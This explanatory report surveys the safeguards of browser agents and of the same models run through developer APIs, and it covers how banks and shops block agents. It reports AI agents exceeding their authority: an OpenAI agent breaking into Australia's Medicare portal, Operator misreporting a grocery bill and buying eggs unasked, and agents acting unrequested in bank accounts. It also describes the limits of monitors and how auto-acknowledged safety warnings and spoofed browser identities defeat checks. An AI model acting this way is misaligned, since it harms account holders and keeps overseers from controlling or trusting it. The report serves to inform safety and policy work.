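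Copilot asks the user to monitor its work or take control on banking and email sites, according to Microsoft's help page as of November 2026. It also asks for supervision when it buys something, books a table, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. The rule for sensitive sites dates from the preview, when Copilot stopped and asked for permission on email, banking and health pages. The later help pages give only banking and email as examples, so it is unclear whether the rule still covers health sites.

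Microsoft advises users not to use Copilot for banking, stock trading or card details, and not to give it access to medical records or government ID numbers. It doesn't block bank sites, so a user who ignores this advice can still have Copilot work in a bank account under supervision.

Passwords have had the firmest protection throughout. Microsoft disabled the agent's access to saved passwords and other form-fill data in the preview, and in November 2026 Copilot still could not use saved passwords, autofill data or the browser's wallet. Google's agent can sign in through the password manager if the user agrees. Copilot can still get into accounts because it shares the browser's cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is. Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies first or starting with a new browser profile, and Anthropic similarly recommends a separate profile for Claude.

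The preview had other restrictions like those in OpenAI's Atlas. The agent could not download files, open other applications, change a site's permissions or reach Edge's own settings. Microsoft's help pages from 2026 do not mention downloads, so it is unclear whether that limit still applies. The November page also omits the Light, Balanced and Strict settings, but it still refers to controls over individual sites, so Microsoft more likely shortened the page than removed the feature.

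### Copilot at work

Microsoft set a stricter default for employers. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an agent for Edge for Business that was restricted to approved sites, and recommended starting with a short list. According to *Configure browsing with Copilot*, Microsoft's May 2026 guide for administrators, the feature does not work until the employer has authorised at least one site. An administrator can add sites individually or switch on Microsoft's own list of common work sites. Copilot needs the employee's input to sign in and to do the final saving or submitting.

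But an employer can make this allowlist work as a blocklist. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* describes how an administrator can allow every site with a single wildcard entry and then list exceptions. Employees cannot change those exceptions, and a blocked entry overrides an allowed one. Two companies with the same version of Edge could therefore have very different policies.

Microsoft has since brought a second agent, Copilot Cowork, into the browser. Nopanen (2026), in *Copilot Cowork browser use*, tested it in August and found that it was off until an administrator enabled it. Cowork works in a hidden Edge tab using the user's own sign-ins, and the user follows its progress through chat updates and a side panel. Someone supervising Cowork relies more on the agent's account of its work than someone using Browse with Copilot, who can watch each click. Such accounts can be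 wrong, as when Operator misreported a grocery bill.

*微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reported that Cowork in Edge became generally available in November 2026 to customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Microsoft also began a preview in which employers can run other companies' agents in separate Edge windows. The organisation's existing identity, permission and security rules apply in those windows, whichever company trained the model.

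### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025 and advertised its agent for "everything that can be delegated", including email, groceries and personal finances. This was more permissive than OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on banking that year.

TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* describes a later version of Comet that asks for the user's approval before clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data from a page directly. The user's answer applies for the rest of the task. This reduces interruptions, but approval for a harmless first click would also cover riskier ones later, unless a separate check stops the agent.

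In November 2025, Perplexity announced that Comet would pause and ask for explicit permission before logging in to an account or making a purchase, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* gives the same two examples. A December blog post by Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, adds sending emails and changing the calendar, but the evidence for those two actions is weaker because the reports of the November announcement do not mention them.

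Comet users gained their own blocklist in the same month. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025) describes a panel on the browser's start page where users can block tasks on particular sites or turn off the agent's web actions completely. The panel helps users who already know which sites to worry about. It doesn't protect users who never open it, whereas Anthropic's and Microsoft's blocklists apply by default.

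None of these accounts reports how often Comet requests permission when it should. This omission matters more because security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in the browser during 2025. Websites have also complained about Comet, and Amazon threatened legal action because the browser did not identify itself as an agent.

### How many agents have documented limits

Comet is one of 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic survey of what developers disclose. The survey's cutoff was 31 December 2025. The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that were publicly available, worked on general tasks and could act with little supervision. Each also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a major company or AI developer.

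Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its approval requirements and safeguards. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, they used only public information and did not run experiments on the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

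| What the public documentation describes | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Some form of watch mode | 5 |
| A browser agent that asks at high-risk steps, such as sign-in and payment | 4 |
| No safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |

Stop buttons were therefore much more common than documented limits on what the agent could do. Safety documentation for browser agents was also poor in general. There was no public information for 24 of their 40 safety fields (60%), compared with 44% of fields for agents inside chat products.

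The figures count agents, not developers, and some companies have more than one agent. They also cover only a selection of prominent products. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at the largest AI companies, so documentation is probably thinner among the smaller ones they left out. Judging from the entry for Comet, the Index has no field for blocked sites, so it cannot show how many agents have a site blocklist.

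A lack of documentation does not prove that an agent lacks a safeguard, as Comet shows. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry reports that the agent did not seem to pause for feedback and that the researchers had not encountered a case where it asked for approval. The month before the Index's cutoff, Perplexity had announced that Comet would ask permission for logins and purchases. Both accounts can be true if the researchers' trials involved neither step or took place before the update.

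The Index's entry for Comet is weak evidence that the browser never asks the user, because the Index's totals may conflict. It counts four browser agents that ask at high-risk steps, but it also lists two of its five browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, as giving users no way to get involved during a task. If the four are among those five, at least one agent is in both groups.

### The three products compared

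The table records the limits for each company's consumer product. "Asks" includes steps that the agent may hand back to the user, and "supervised" means that the agent calls for the user's attention or asks the user to take control. "Undocumented" means that none of the sources above describes a rule, but the company may still have one, especially in the case of Comet, whose entries are about a year older than Microsoft's.

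None of the three companies lists government sites as a category. A tax return or benefits claim could still trigger Google's confirmation for web forms, and Microsoft's advice about government ID numbers would apply to many such forms. But neither company describes a check that recognises government sites, though both describe one for banks.

| | Google: auto browse | Microsoft: Browse with Copilot | Perplexity: Comet |
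|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Asks before opening the site (August 2026) | Supervised (November 2026) | Undocumented (December 2025) |
| Email | Asks before sending (August 2026) | Supervised (November 2026) | Asks before sending (December 2025) |
| Government | Undocumented (August 2026) | Undocumented (November 2026) | Undocumented (December 2025) |
| Purchases | Asks; the user may have to finish (August 2026) | Supervised (November 2026) | Asks (November 2025) |
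| Passwords | Asks before using a saved one (August 2026) | Blocked from saved ones (November 2026) | Asks before logging in (November 2025) |

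## The same models run by other software

Outside companies and programmers can use a developer interface (API) to build their own agents on the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model's trained refusals still apply in these agents, but the site blocklist, watch mode and permission prompts are part of the vendor's product, so the agents lack them unless the developer rebuilds them.

When OpenAI released Operator's model to developers in March 2025, it listed the risks that the release added. It also turned two of Operator's automatic pauses into warnings that the developer's software had to handle.

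### Operator's model without Operator

On 11 March 2025, OpenAI opened the model to selected developers under the name computer-use-preview. Microsoft also offered it on Azure, its cloud service, to customers who registered and met its eligibility criteria.

OpenAI added a section to Operator's system card about the risks of giving developers access to the model. The model was more likely to make mistakes outside a browser. It scored only 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, so OpenAI recommended human oversight for such tasks. A prompt injection could do more damage on someone's own computer than in OpenAI's remote browser. Criminals could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. Developers could also edit the system message, which made it easier to get the model to take actions that its rules forbid.

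A developer who wrote a new system message would lose any limit that existed only in OpenAI's version, probably including the ban on song lyrics. The model would still tend to refuse bank transfers because it was trained to, but the developer could now instruct it to make them.

The system card gives some idea of how well trained refusals resist manipulation. On StrongREJECT, the academic test of manipulation techniques, Operator's model scored 0.66 out of 1 against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request, while ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.37. OpenAI's addendum of May 2025 gives 37% for the GPT-4o version of Operator, which is the earlier card's figure for GPT-4o itself, so one of the two documents may list the wrong model's score. On either figure, a determined person would often have got past the refusals.

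OpenAI also had testers try to get around the model's refusals through the API, provoke harmful mistakes outside the browser and find cases where it failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI reported only in general terms that the safeguards helped but that mistakes and misuse by developers remained possible. The refusal rates published for Operator therefore may not hold under another company's instructions.

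| Safeguard in Operator | What a developer had in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals, such as for bank transfers | The same training, under instructions that the developer could rewrite |
| OpenAI's standing instructions | The developer's own instructions |
| Confirmation before purchases and messages | A question from the model, which the developer's software had to show to someone |
| Watch mode on sensitive sites | A warning about the site |
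| Pause after a suspected prompt injection | A warning about the screen |
| Site blocklist | Nothing comparable among the API safety measures that OpenAI listed |
| Takeover for passwords and payment details | Whatever the developer built |

The model could still write "Should I proceed?", but confirmation also required someone to answer. Nobody would be there to do that in a program that processes invoices overnight, so the developer had to decide whether the program should wait, give up or reply yes.

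Developers also missed the improvement that users of OpenAI's Operator received with the o3 model in May 2025. For the next several months, those users had a model that was much harder to argue out of a refusal than the one developers were building on.

### Warnings that someone has to acknowledge

The API could attach a warning to the model's next proposed action. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* describes three kinds:

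- **Malicious instructions:** the screenshot appears to contain text meant to change the model's behaviour.
- **Irrelevant site:** the current site does not seem to fit the conversation so far.
- **Sensitive site:** the agent has reached a site where mistakes could be costly.

The first check needs only the screenshot. The other two need the page's address, which the developer's software might not supply. In Operator, OpenAI ran the browser, so it always knew the address.

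After a warning, the developer's software had to send an acknowledgement with the next screenshot. Otherwise, the API rejected the request and the task stopped. One programmer ran into this error and asked about it on OpenAI's developer forum, in a post titled *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*.

Microsoft tells developers to pass every warning to the user. If the warning is about a suspicious instruction or an irrelevant site, the user should check that the agent is still doing what they asked. On a sensitive site, the developer should make sure the user is actively watching. Microsoft calls this watch mode, as OpenAI does, but leaves its design to the developer. It suggests measuring whether the user is engaging with the application.

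Suppose a small company had used the preview model to build a bill-paying assistant. When the agent reached the website of the customer's bank, the API could return a sensitive-site warning. A careful developer would pause the agent, display the page and continue only while the customer was watching, but a careless one could acknowledge the warning in the background without the customer knowing. The API required an acknowledgement either way, and nothing in the exchange, as Microsoft documents it, would show whether a person had made the decision.

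Some starter kits, the sample programs that developers copy to begin a project, acknowledge the warnings automatically. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* says this default is unsuitable for production. The example from Orgo, which rents out computers for agents to use, keeps a person involved in handling the warnings.

Operator's prompt injection monitor was useful because the agent stopped after an alarm. If the software acknowledges alarms automatically and the agent continues, even a monitor that detects every injection won't stop the attacks.

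The temptation is understandable, though. If the API's checker raised false alarms as often as Operator's monitor did, a business that ran 1,000 tasks of 30 screens each overnight would have about 100 alarms to review in the morning, most of them harmless.

### After the preview model

OpenAI shut down the preview model on 23 July 2026, a little over 16 months after releasing it. *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, a guide from the browser-hosting company Browserless, confirms that requests to the model no longer work. OpenAI had emailed developers the shutdown date in advance, according to the forum post *Deprecation notice*. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice.

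A trained refusal is specific to the model that has it, so developers who relied on the preview model to decline bank transfers had to test whether its replacement did the same. An allowlist in their own software would have kept working after the model changed.

Computer use is now built into OpenAI's general models instead of a separate one, but the safety warnings remain. The sample program in OpenAI's current guide stops when a safety check is pending, so an agent that uses the code unchanged will stop too. OpenAI tells developers to add a way to continue only if their application can handle human approval.

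Most of the guide's other safety advice concerns limits the developer should build. The developer's application "owns the session, permissions, and cleanup", and the samples show how narrow those permissions can be. In one, the model must open a parcel's details on a fictional pickup page. The software lets it take screenshots and left-click on one control, but all other clicks, typing and scrolling fail. The program checks the click again just before performing it, in case the page has changed. In another sample, the model fills in a visitor badge, and the software accepts only the name Mira.

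These limits do not depend on the model's judgment, but they are practical only because the task is tiny. The developer of a bill-paying assistant cannot list every legitimate click on hundreds of suppliers' sites and would need broader rules, such as a list of permitted sites and an approval before any payment.

OpenAI recommends having GPT-6 Astra write programs instead of proposing single clicks, which makes broader rules harder to enforce. Its sample, which it calls a conservative demonstration, shows each program to a person and runs it only after the person types "yes". Few people could spot the one line in a page of code that submits a payment, so OpenAI expects a finished product to enforce rules for particular actions in the software that runs the code. It warns that removing the approval prompt does not add those rules.

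In September 2026, OpenAI added a hosted browser to its Agents API, a service that manages long-running agents for other companies. OpenAI runs both the model and the browser, as it did in Operator, but the developer's application handles website approvals and sign-in, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Users see whatever the developer has designed, instead of the prompt that OpenAI shows in ChatGPT's own cloud browser before the agent opens a new site.

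The same service offers sandboxes, isolated computers in which agents can run code. OpenAI gives the sandboxes open access to the internet by default, but the developer can cut off access or restrict it to an allowlist of up to 100 exact site names. That is enough for an agent that collects invoices from a dozen suppliers, but not for one that researches a subject across the web.

OpenAI's business customers get much more of this ready-made. In a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, administrators can set separately whether OpenAI's agents may visit a site, upload files to it or download files from it, and a block overrides any conflicting permission. An administrator could, for example, let agents read a client's site but not upload documents to it. Developers using the API can have the same controls, but they have to write and maintain them.

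Since 30 October 2026, eligible developers have been able to let a second model approve or deny some requests, based on what the user wanted and how risky the action is. This helps agents that work when nobody is present. Developers have to switch the feature on and pay for the extra text the second model processes, which gives those on tight budgets a reason to do without it. In ChatGPT, the equivalent checks on browser actions are free for signed-in users.

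### What Anthropic and Google ask of developers

When Anthropic's detectors flag a possible prompt injection, they alert Claude instead of the developer's software. This gives some protection even to developers who do not know about the detectors, and a starter kit cannot remove it by acknowledging warnings automatically. The drawback is that the protection depends on Claude responding well to the alert, whereas a warning that the software handles properly stops the agent regardless of how the model responds.

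Much like OpenAI, Anthropic recommends that developers use a site allowlist but doesn't provide them with the category list used in Claude in Chrome. A 2026 open-source extension gives Claude the same browser tools without that list. Claude's trained refusals would still apply there, but it is hard to say how much they would prevent without published recall figures.

Google gives the broadest advice. It describes computer use in its Gemini API as a preview that may make errors and have security weaknesses. It recommends supervising important tasks closely, and advises developers not to use computer use for critical decisions, sensitive data, or actions where they could not correct a serious error. Paying an electricity bill from a bank account involves sensitive data and may be hard to reverse, so a developer who followed this advice would not build the bill-paying assistant.

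That advice doesn't block the bank's site, however. Developers using Google's model get a recommendation instead of the prompt that Chrome users see. For individual actions, Google tells developers in its guide that their software should halt the agent or handle the interruption after a block. As with OpenAI's warnings, the developer's program has to stop the agent.

### Refusals tested outside the vendors' products

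If other software runs a model without the vendor's site lists and prompts, protection against a harmful request depends heavily on whether the model refuses it. Kuntz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OS-Harm*, a benchmark that runs models in a simulated desktop built on OSWorld, outside the vendors' consumer products.

The benchmark has 150 tasks in applications such as an email program, a code editor and a browser. It covers the same three sources of risk that OpenAI described for Operator: a user who asks for something harmful, planted instructions, and the model's own mistakes. The harms include harassment, disinformation and data theft. Because people would take too long to read every run, the researchers had a language model judge whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had behaved safely. They compared its verdicts with people's, using a measure that combines precision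 and recall, with a maximum of 1. The judge scored 0.76 on completion and 0.79 on safety, which is good enough to compare models roughly but leaves many individual verdicts in doubt.

Agents based on o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all complied with many of the deliberately harmful requests without an elaborate trick by the user. They were also fairly vulnerable to planted instructions and occasionally did something unsafe unprompted.

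These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are more resistant. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. *OS-Harm* also did not run the same requests in ChatGPT or Claude's own extension, so it does not show how many those products would have stopped.

OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra comes closer to that comparison, although it measures careless actions instead of refusals. The results suggest that a developer who leaves out OpenAI's written confirmation policy loses much more protection against unauthorised transactions with GPT-5.6 Sol than with Astra. Two programs with identical safeguards can differ greatly in how safely they handle money because one runs a model trained to be more cautious.

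### Policies, blocked accounts and monitoring

The vendors also take their own steps to prevent misuse by developers. OpenAI's usage policies cover all its services, including the API, and forbid users to bypass its safety measures. OpenAI can also monitor how customers use its models, because the models run on its servers even when the browser does not. When it released the preview model, it expanded its monitoring to look for manipulation of the model, large-scale misuse and suspicious patterns of use.

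OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide from mid-2026, describes how a company can lose access to GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and a company that repeatedly sends high-risk ones first receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access.

This would be harsh on a developer with one bad customer among thousands, so OpenAI recommends attaching an anonymous identifier to each user's requests, which lets it block only the offending user. The identifiers are optional, and the developer has to keep a blocked user from opening a new account.

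The guide says that OpenAI may currently restrict identifiers for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. In practice, this process has little to do with banks or shopping. The classifier, as described, does not check whether an assistant is making forbidden bank transfers for willing customers.

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring alongside GPT-6 Astra that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the stakes are high, such as when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system checks whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. It can alert the developer and, in some cases, stop the conversation. The developer's software then has to stop sending more actions, and someone should compare what the agent did with what the user wanted.

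The system has several limits, which OpenAI sets out plainly:

- It reviews actions while the agent continues, so a payment may go through before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not reverse the payment.
- It can miss problems and flag legitimate work.
- Whether it can stop a conversation automatically depends on how the developer's software keeps track of that conversation. For other supported requests, it can only send an alert.
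- It does not cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, although this matters less for Astra, which can use tools only through the newer one.

OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A confirmation comes before the payment, while the monitor may come after it.

The monitor also addresses a different problem than Operator's transfer ban did. It checks whether the agent is doing what the user wanted, so it may not flag a bank transfer that the user asked for. Monitoring can catch a hijacked or careless agent in another company's software, but it is a poor replacement for a rule that applies regardless of what the user wants.

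### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government site with figures on the public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, officials told Health Tech World (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached both public and non-public files.

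The agent does not seem to have been a consumer product or another company's software. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it found the 18 June breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. These accounts do not establish whether the agent had a site blocklist, an allowlist or a confirmation policy, or whether any monitor was running. The breach is therefore not evidence that one of ChatGPT's limits failed, or that a developer had removed one.

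The circumstances suggest which limits could have helped. The agent exploited a weakness in the portal's public reporting interface and needed no account or password, so a takeover for sign-in would never have started. A blocklist of the usual categories, such as gambling and adult sites, would not have included a page of health statistics. Even a limit to relevant sites might have let the agent in, since the portal was an obvious source for health research. A rule that let the agent read the site but send nothing unusual to it would have been more useful, as would an allowlist that left the portal out.

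For Astra and similar models, OpenAI says it now isolates its internal development work more strictly and monitors everything the agents do, including their written reasoning.

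## Banks and shops that block agents themselves

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks restricted AI agents in customer accounts. The companies that make the agents had been loosening their own restrictions. Earlier that year, for example, Anthropic had replaced its block on financial sites with a permission prompt. A customer could now approve Claude's request to open a bank's site, but the bank could still block Claude.

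### What the banks had seen

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026. On 13 October, CNBC reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking Muse and other outside agents from direct access to accounts (cited in 송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). On its quarterly results call, the bank cited the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). By 22 October, news reports had also named Bank of America, Citi, Charles Schwab and Morgan Stanley as blocking such agents.

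*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based largely on unnamed sources, gives the fullest account of what the banks had seen. In most cases, a customer had given an agent a username and password and asked it to do something, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. In other cases, agents seemed to take actions that nobody had asked for, or phoned call centres, which blocking agents on the website would not prevent.

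This is weak evidence of agents going out of control. The banks gave no number of cases and described no losses. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent, so customers may have requested some of the actions that appeared independent. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, although it had begun blocking outside agents. The evidence that customers were sharing passwords is stronger. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that password sharing explained many of the cases.

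### Reading an account without paying from it

The banks published different amounts of detail about their restrictions, and some dealt only with who pays when something goes wrong.

| Bank | Restriction on outside agents | Who bears the loss, according to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not operate in customer accounts | No specific clause reported |
| Bank of America | Limited access to consumer deposits | Still developing rules |
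| Citi | May not log in or make transactions | The customer |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked from its platforms | No specific clause reported |
| Charles Schwab | Tighter controls, without reported details | No specific clause reported |
| Wells Fargo | No specific block reported | The customer |
| PNC and Citizens | No specific block reported | The customer |

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* list AI agents as a form of unauthorised access to its systems. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that a person should have to approve any payment that leaves a customer's account. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) includes his comment and Citi's statement that customers can still give approved providers read-only access.

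With read-only access, software can see balances and transactions but cannot make a payment. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes this as the limit the big banks set within a single week. An agent with this access could check whether an account held enough for an electricity bill and whether last month's payment had gone through, but the customer would have to pay the bill.

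OpenAI set a similar limit for ChatGPT agent, but it relied on the model to refuse transfers, and the model did not always refuse. A read-only connection is more reliable because it offers no way to pay, even if the model misjudges the request.

Banks faced a similar problem with budgeting apps. Data aggregators, the companies that collect account information for such apps, used to ask customers for their passwords and log in as them. American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* reports that in 2018 JPMorgan Chase signed one of the first data-sharing agreements with Plaid, the largest US aggregator, partly because password sharing was a security risk. The bank later reached a deal to charge Plaid for the data. Banks could come to treat agents the same way, deciding what an agent can see and possibly charging for it.

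### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Citi added a section on outside agents to its online user agreement in November 2026 and cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent a password, the bank treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, including actions that are based on misread instructions or go beyond what the customer allowed. The same applies if the password leaks and someone else uses it. Citi accepts no duty to check whether an action matches the customer's instructions, and leaves the customer to monitor the agent.

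Under Citi's terms, if a customer asks an agent to pay a $90 electricity bill and it pays $900, the customer is responsible for the $810 overpayment. The customer is also responsible if the agent pays correctly but a thief later steals the password from the company that runs the agent and transfers $5,000.

US law may not allow the second result. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Banks’ responsibility for scams* explains that a customer who promptly reports stolen account access can lose no more than $50. The thief's transfer would therefore cost the customer $50 under that rule and $5,000 under Citi's clause.

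The customer has a weaker case in the first example. 송 cites the regulator's official interpretation of Regulation E, the rule that puts this protection into effect. Under it, a customer who gives another person access to an account is fully liable if that person does more than the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop that person. Its examples are relatives and colleagues, and it does not mention software. No court or regulator appears to have tested whether the interpretation covers an AI agent, or whether a bank can define a thief's transfer as authorised.

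Citi's agreement makes an exception for what "applicable law" permits, so the law may override it in some cases. Another section already treats any access with the customer's login details as authorised, whoever is using them. The November change applies that rule explicitly to agents, which makes it harder for a customer to claim not to have known about it.

Other banks took similar steps in the same month. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens warned its customers by email that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Wells Fargo's new terms, in effect from 24 November, include AI agents among a customer's representatives and cover even transactions the customer did not want or intend.

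The banks had a reason to act before a dispute reached court. In January 2026, the lawyer John Lande had warned in *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) that agents could greatly increase banks' liability under the same federal law. He gives the example of a customer who denies making a purchase because the AI made it. If such claims succeeded, the bank would have to refund transactions it could not have recognised as mistakes.

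Robinhood, the investment app, also leaves the risk with the customer but limits the possible loss. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, it keeps an agent's money in a separate account with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. If a customer puts $500 in that account, a hijacked agent could spend roughly that much at most. American Express went further for card purchases in April 2026, when it committed to covering some of the liability when an agent buys something.

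### Security and deposits

The banks say they restrict agents for security reasons. This concern is serious because a hijacked agent signed in to a bank account can do more damage than one on almost any other site. Bank of America also says it wants to prevent cases where customers cannot trace money that an agent has moved.

Agents that work perfectly could also cost banks a lot of money. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing because moving it is a chore. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest. Albu reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimates that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer's interest would rise from $10 a year to between $330 and $500.

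JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. That is an upper estimate, since agents would not move every deposit and some of the money has to stay to cover everyday payments. A tenth of that cost would still be almost $5 billion a year.

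Banks warned regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-paying products, according to the Financial Times report that Albu summarises. The regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, perhaps because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans.

A rule that lets agents view accounts but not make payments protects customers from theft and the bank from losing deposits, so the restrictions alone don't show which motive matters more. How banks treat their own agents is better evidence. Citi's new section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides, and JPMorgan Chase plans to keep outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready. There is a fair security argument for this, because a bank can test its own agent more thoroughly than Meta's. A bank also has a commercial reason to favor its own agent, which it can prevent from recommending a competitor's savings account.

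### Shops, airlines and review sites

Amazon, eBay, Delta and Yelp have also restricted outside agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned "buy-for-me" agents and automated ordering without human review, unless eBay gives permission.

Shops also have security reasons to block agents. Many customers have a payment card on file, and an agent that misreads a request can charge it, as Operator did when it bought eggs without asking. The shop may then have to handle a complaint or a return. But the possible loss is usually much smaller than from a bank account, and the customer can often send the goods back.

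The commercial reasons are therefore more important. A person who searches a shop's site sees adverts and recommendations, and may buy something else. An agent told to find the cheapest black T-shirt will probably ignore these and compare prices elsewhere. Similarly, an airline could lose the chance to sell a better seat, and a review site funded by advertising earns little from an agent that only extracts a restaurant's address.

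Meta has responded to such blocks by arguing that a site that blocks Muse also turns away the customer using it. This argument is strong for shops, because a customer whose agent can't buy shoes at one shop may let it buy them at another. It is weaker for banks, because switching banks is harder than switching shops, and customers will probably log in themselves instead. The argument also holds only if the agent is doing what the customer wants, which the site usually can't check.

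### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. It alleged that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission and presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same permission as the customer, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising.

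Comet had its users' permission to enter their Amazon accounts but did not have Amazon's, and the central question is whether the users' permission was enough. In March 2026, a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on this point and granted it a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. A federal appeals court ruled on the injunction in August 2026. The trial court still has to decide whether Perplexity broke the law.

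A bank that wants to keep agents out has to rely on its own software and its contract with the customer if the customer's permission is enough for an agent to use the site. If the agent also needs the bank's permission, the bank could sue the agent's developer, even if its software failed to detect the agent.

### How a site recognises an agent

A browser sends a short text with each request, giving its name and version. An agent could identify itself this way, but the site can't verify the name because any program can send any name. ChatGPT agent sometimes sent a name that looked like ordinary Chrome's.

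OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a more reliable form of identification, a digital signature on every request. It used HTTP Message Signatures, a public technical standard, and worked in three steps:

1. OpenAI's software signed selected parts of the request with a secret key.
2. The request carried the signature, a list of the parts it covered, and the address chatgpt.com as the signer.
3. The site could check the signature against a matching public key from OpenAI.

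Another program could copy the name "ChatGPT" into its requests, but it could not produce a valid signature without the secret key. A shop could therefore admit ChatGPT agent and block unknown agents, or do the reverse.

The signature proves only which company's agent sent the request. A bank still would not know whether the customer had asked for a transfer or a planted instruction had hijacked the agent. Signatures also help only with agents that use them. When an agent works in the customer's own browser, its requests can look much like the customer's because they carry the same cookies and come from the same computer. Some agent software also deliberately evades detection.

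Without a signature, a site has to infer from a visitor's behaviour whether the visitor is a person. In Digital Transactions (2026), a company that works with banks says that banks cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for one. Their fraud detection was trained on years of human behaviour and produces both false positives and false negatives.

Even an accurate detector could block more people than agents. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, 1% of them by agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agent logins while wrongly flagging 1% of the human logins. It would block 9,000 agent logins and 9,900 human logins. The bank could block fewer people by making the detector less sensitive, but then more agents would get in.

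Ordinary bot checks also stop agents that site owners would allow. Most of these checks predate browser agents and are meant to block automated attacks and scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. An agent ordering groceries for a customer can resemble a scraper because it often runs in a data centre and may click faster than a person. The shop's software may respond with a CAPTCHA, which OpenAI's current rules do not let an agent solve without the user's confirmation. If the user is away, the agent cannot continue with the order.

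Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes sites that block agents for security, sites that mistake them for scrapers, and companies that block them by choice. The user sees much the same failure in each case. A shop can prevent the mistaken blocks by checking for a trusted signature before running its other bot checks, but someone has to set this up and decide which companies to trust.

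### What a site can do that a developer cannot

A site's block does not depend on who built the agent. If JPMorgan Chase recognises and refuses an agent, the block applies whether the model is Claude or GPT-6 Astra and whether the software is ChatGPT or a small company's bill-paying assistant, even if the user has turned off every approval. It also applies if the developer has left out OpenAI's confirmation policy or Anthropic's site list, because the bank runs its own controls.

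A bank or shop that blocks agents protects only its own site. JPMorgan Chase's block, for example, does not protect customers of a local credit union. A developer that blocks all financial sites protects its users at thousands of small banks that may have no way to detect agents. The developer's software runs the agent, so it can check every address against its list without having to detect which visitors are agents.

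The bank has better information about the account. It can see that a payee is new or that a transfer is unusually large, and it can require a one-time code before the money leaves. This can stop a suspicious payment even if the bank doesn't know that an agent requested it. It helps less if the customer has given the agent access to the codes.

The banks' restrictions may last no longer than the developers' limits. Citi can change its terms and can cut off any agent without notice. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America describe their restrictions as temporary while they develop protective tools and rules on liability. Several executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the banks will have to compromise.
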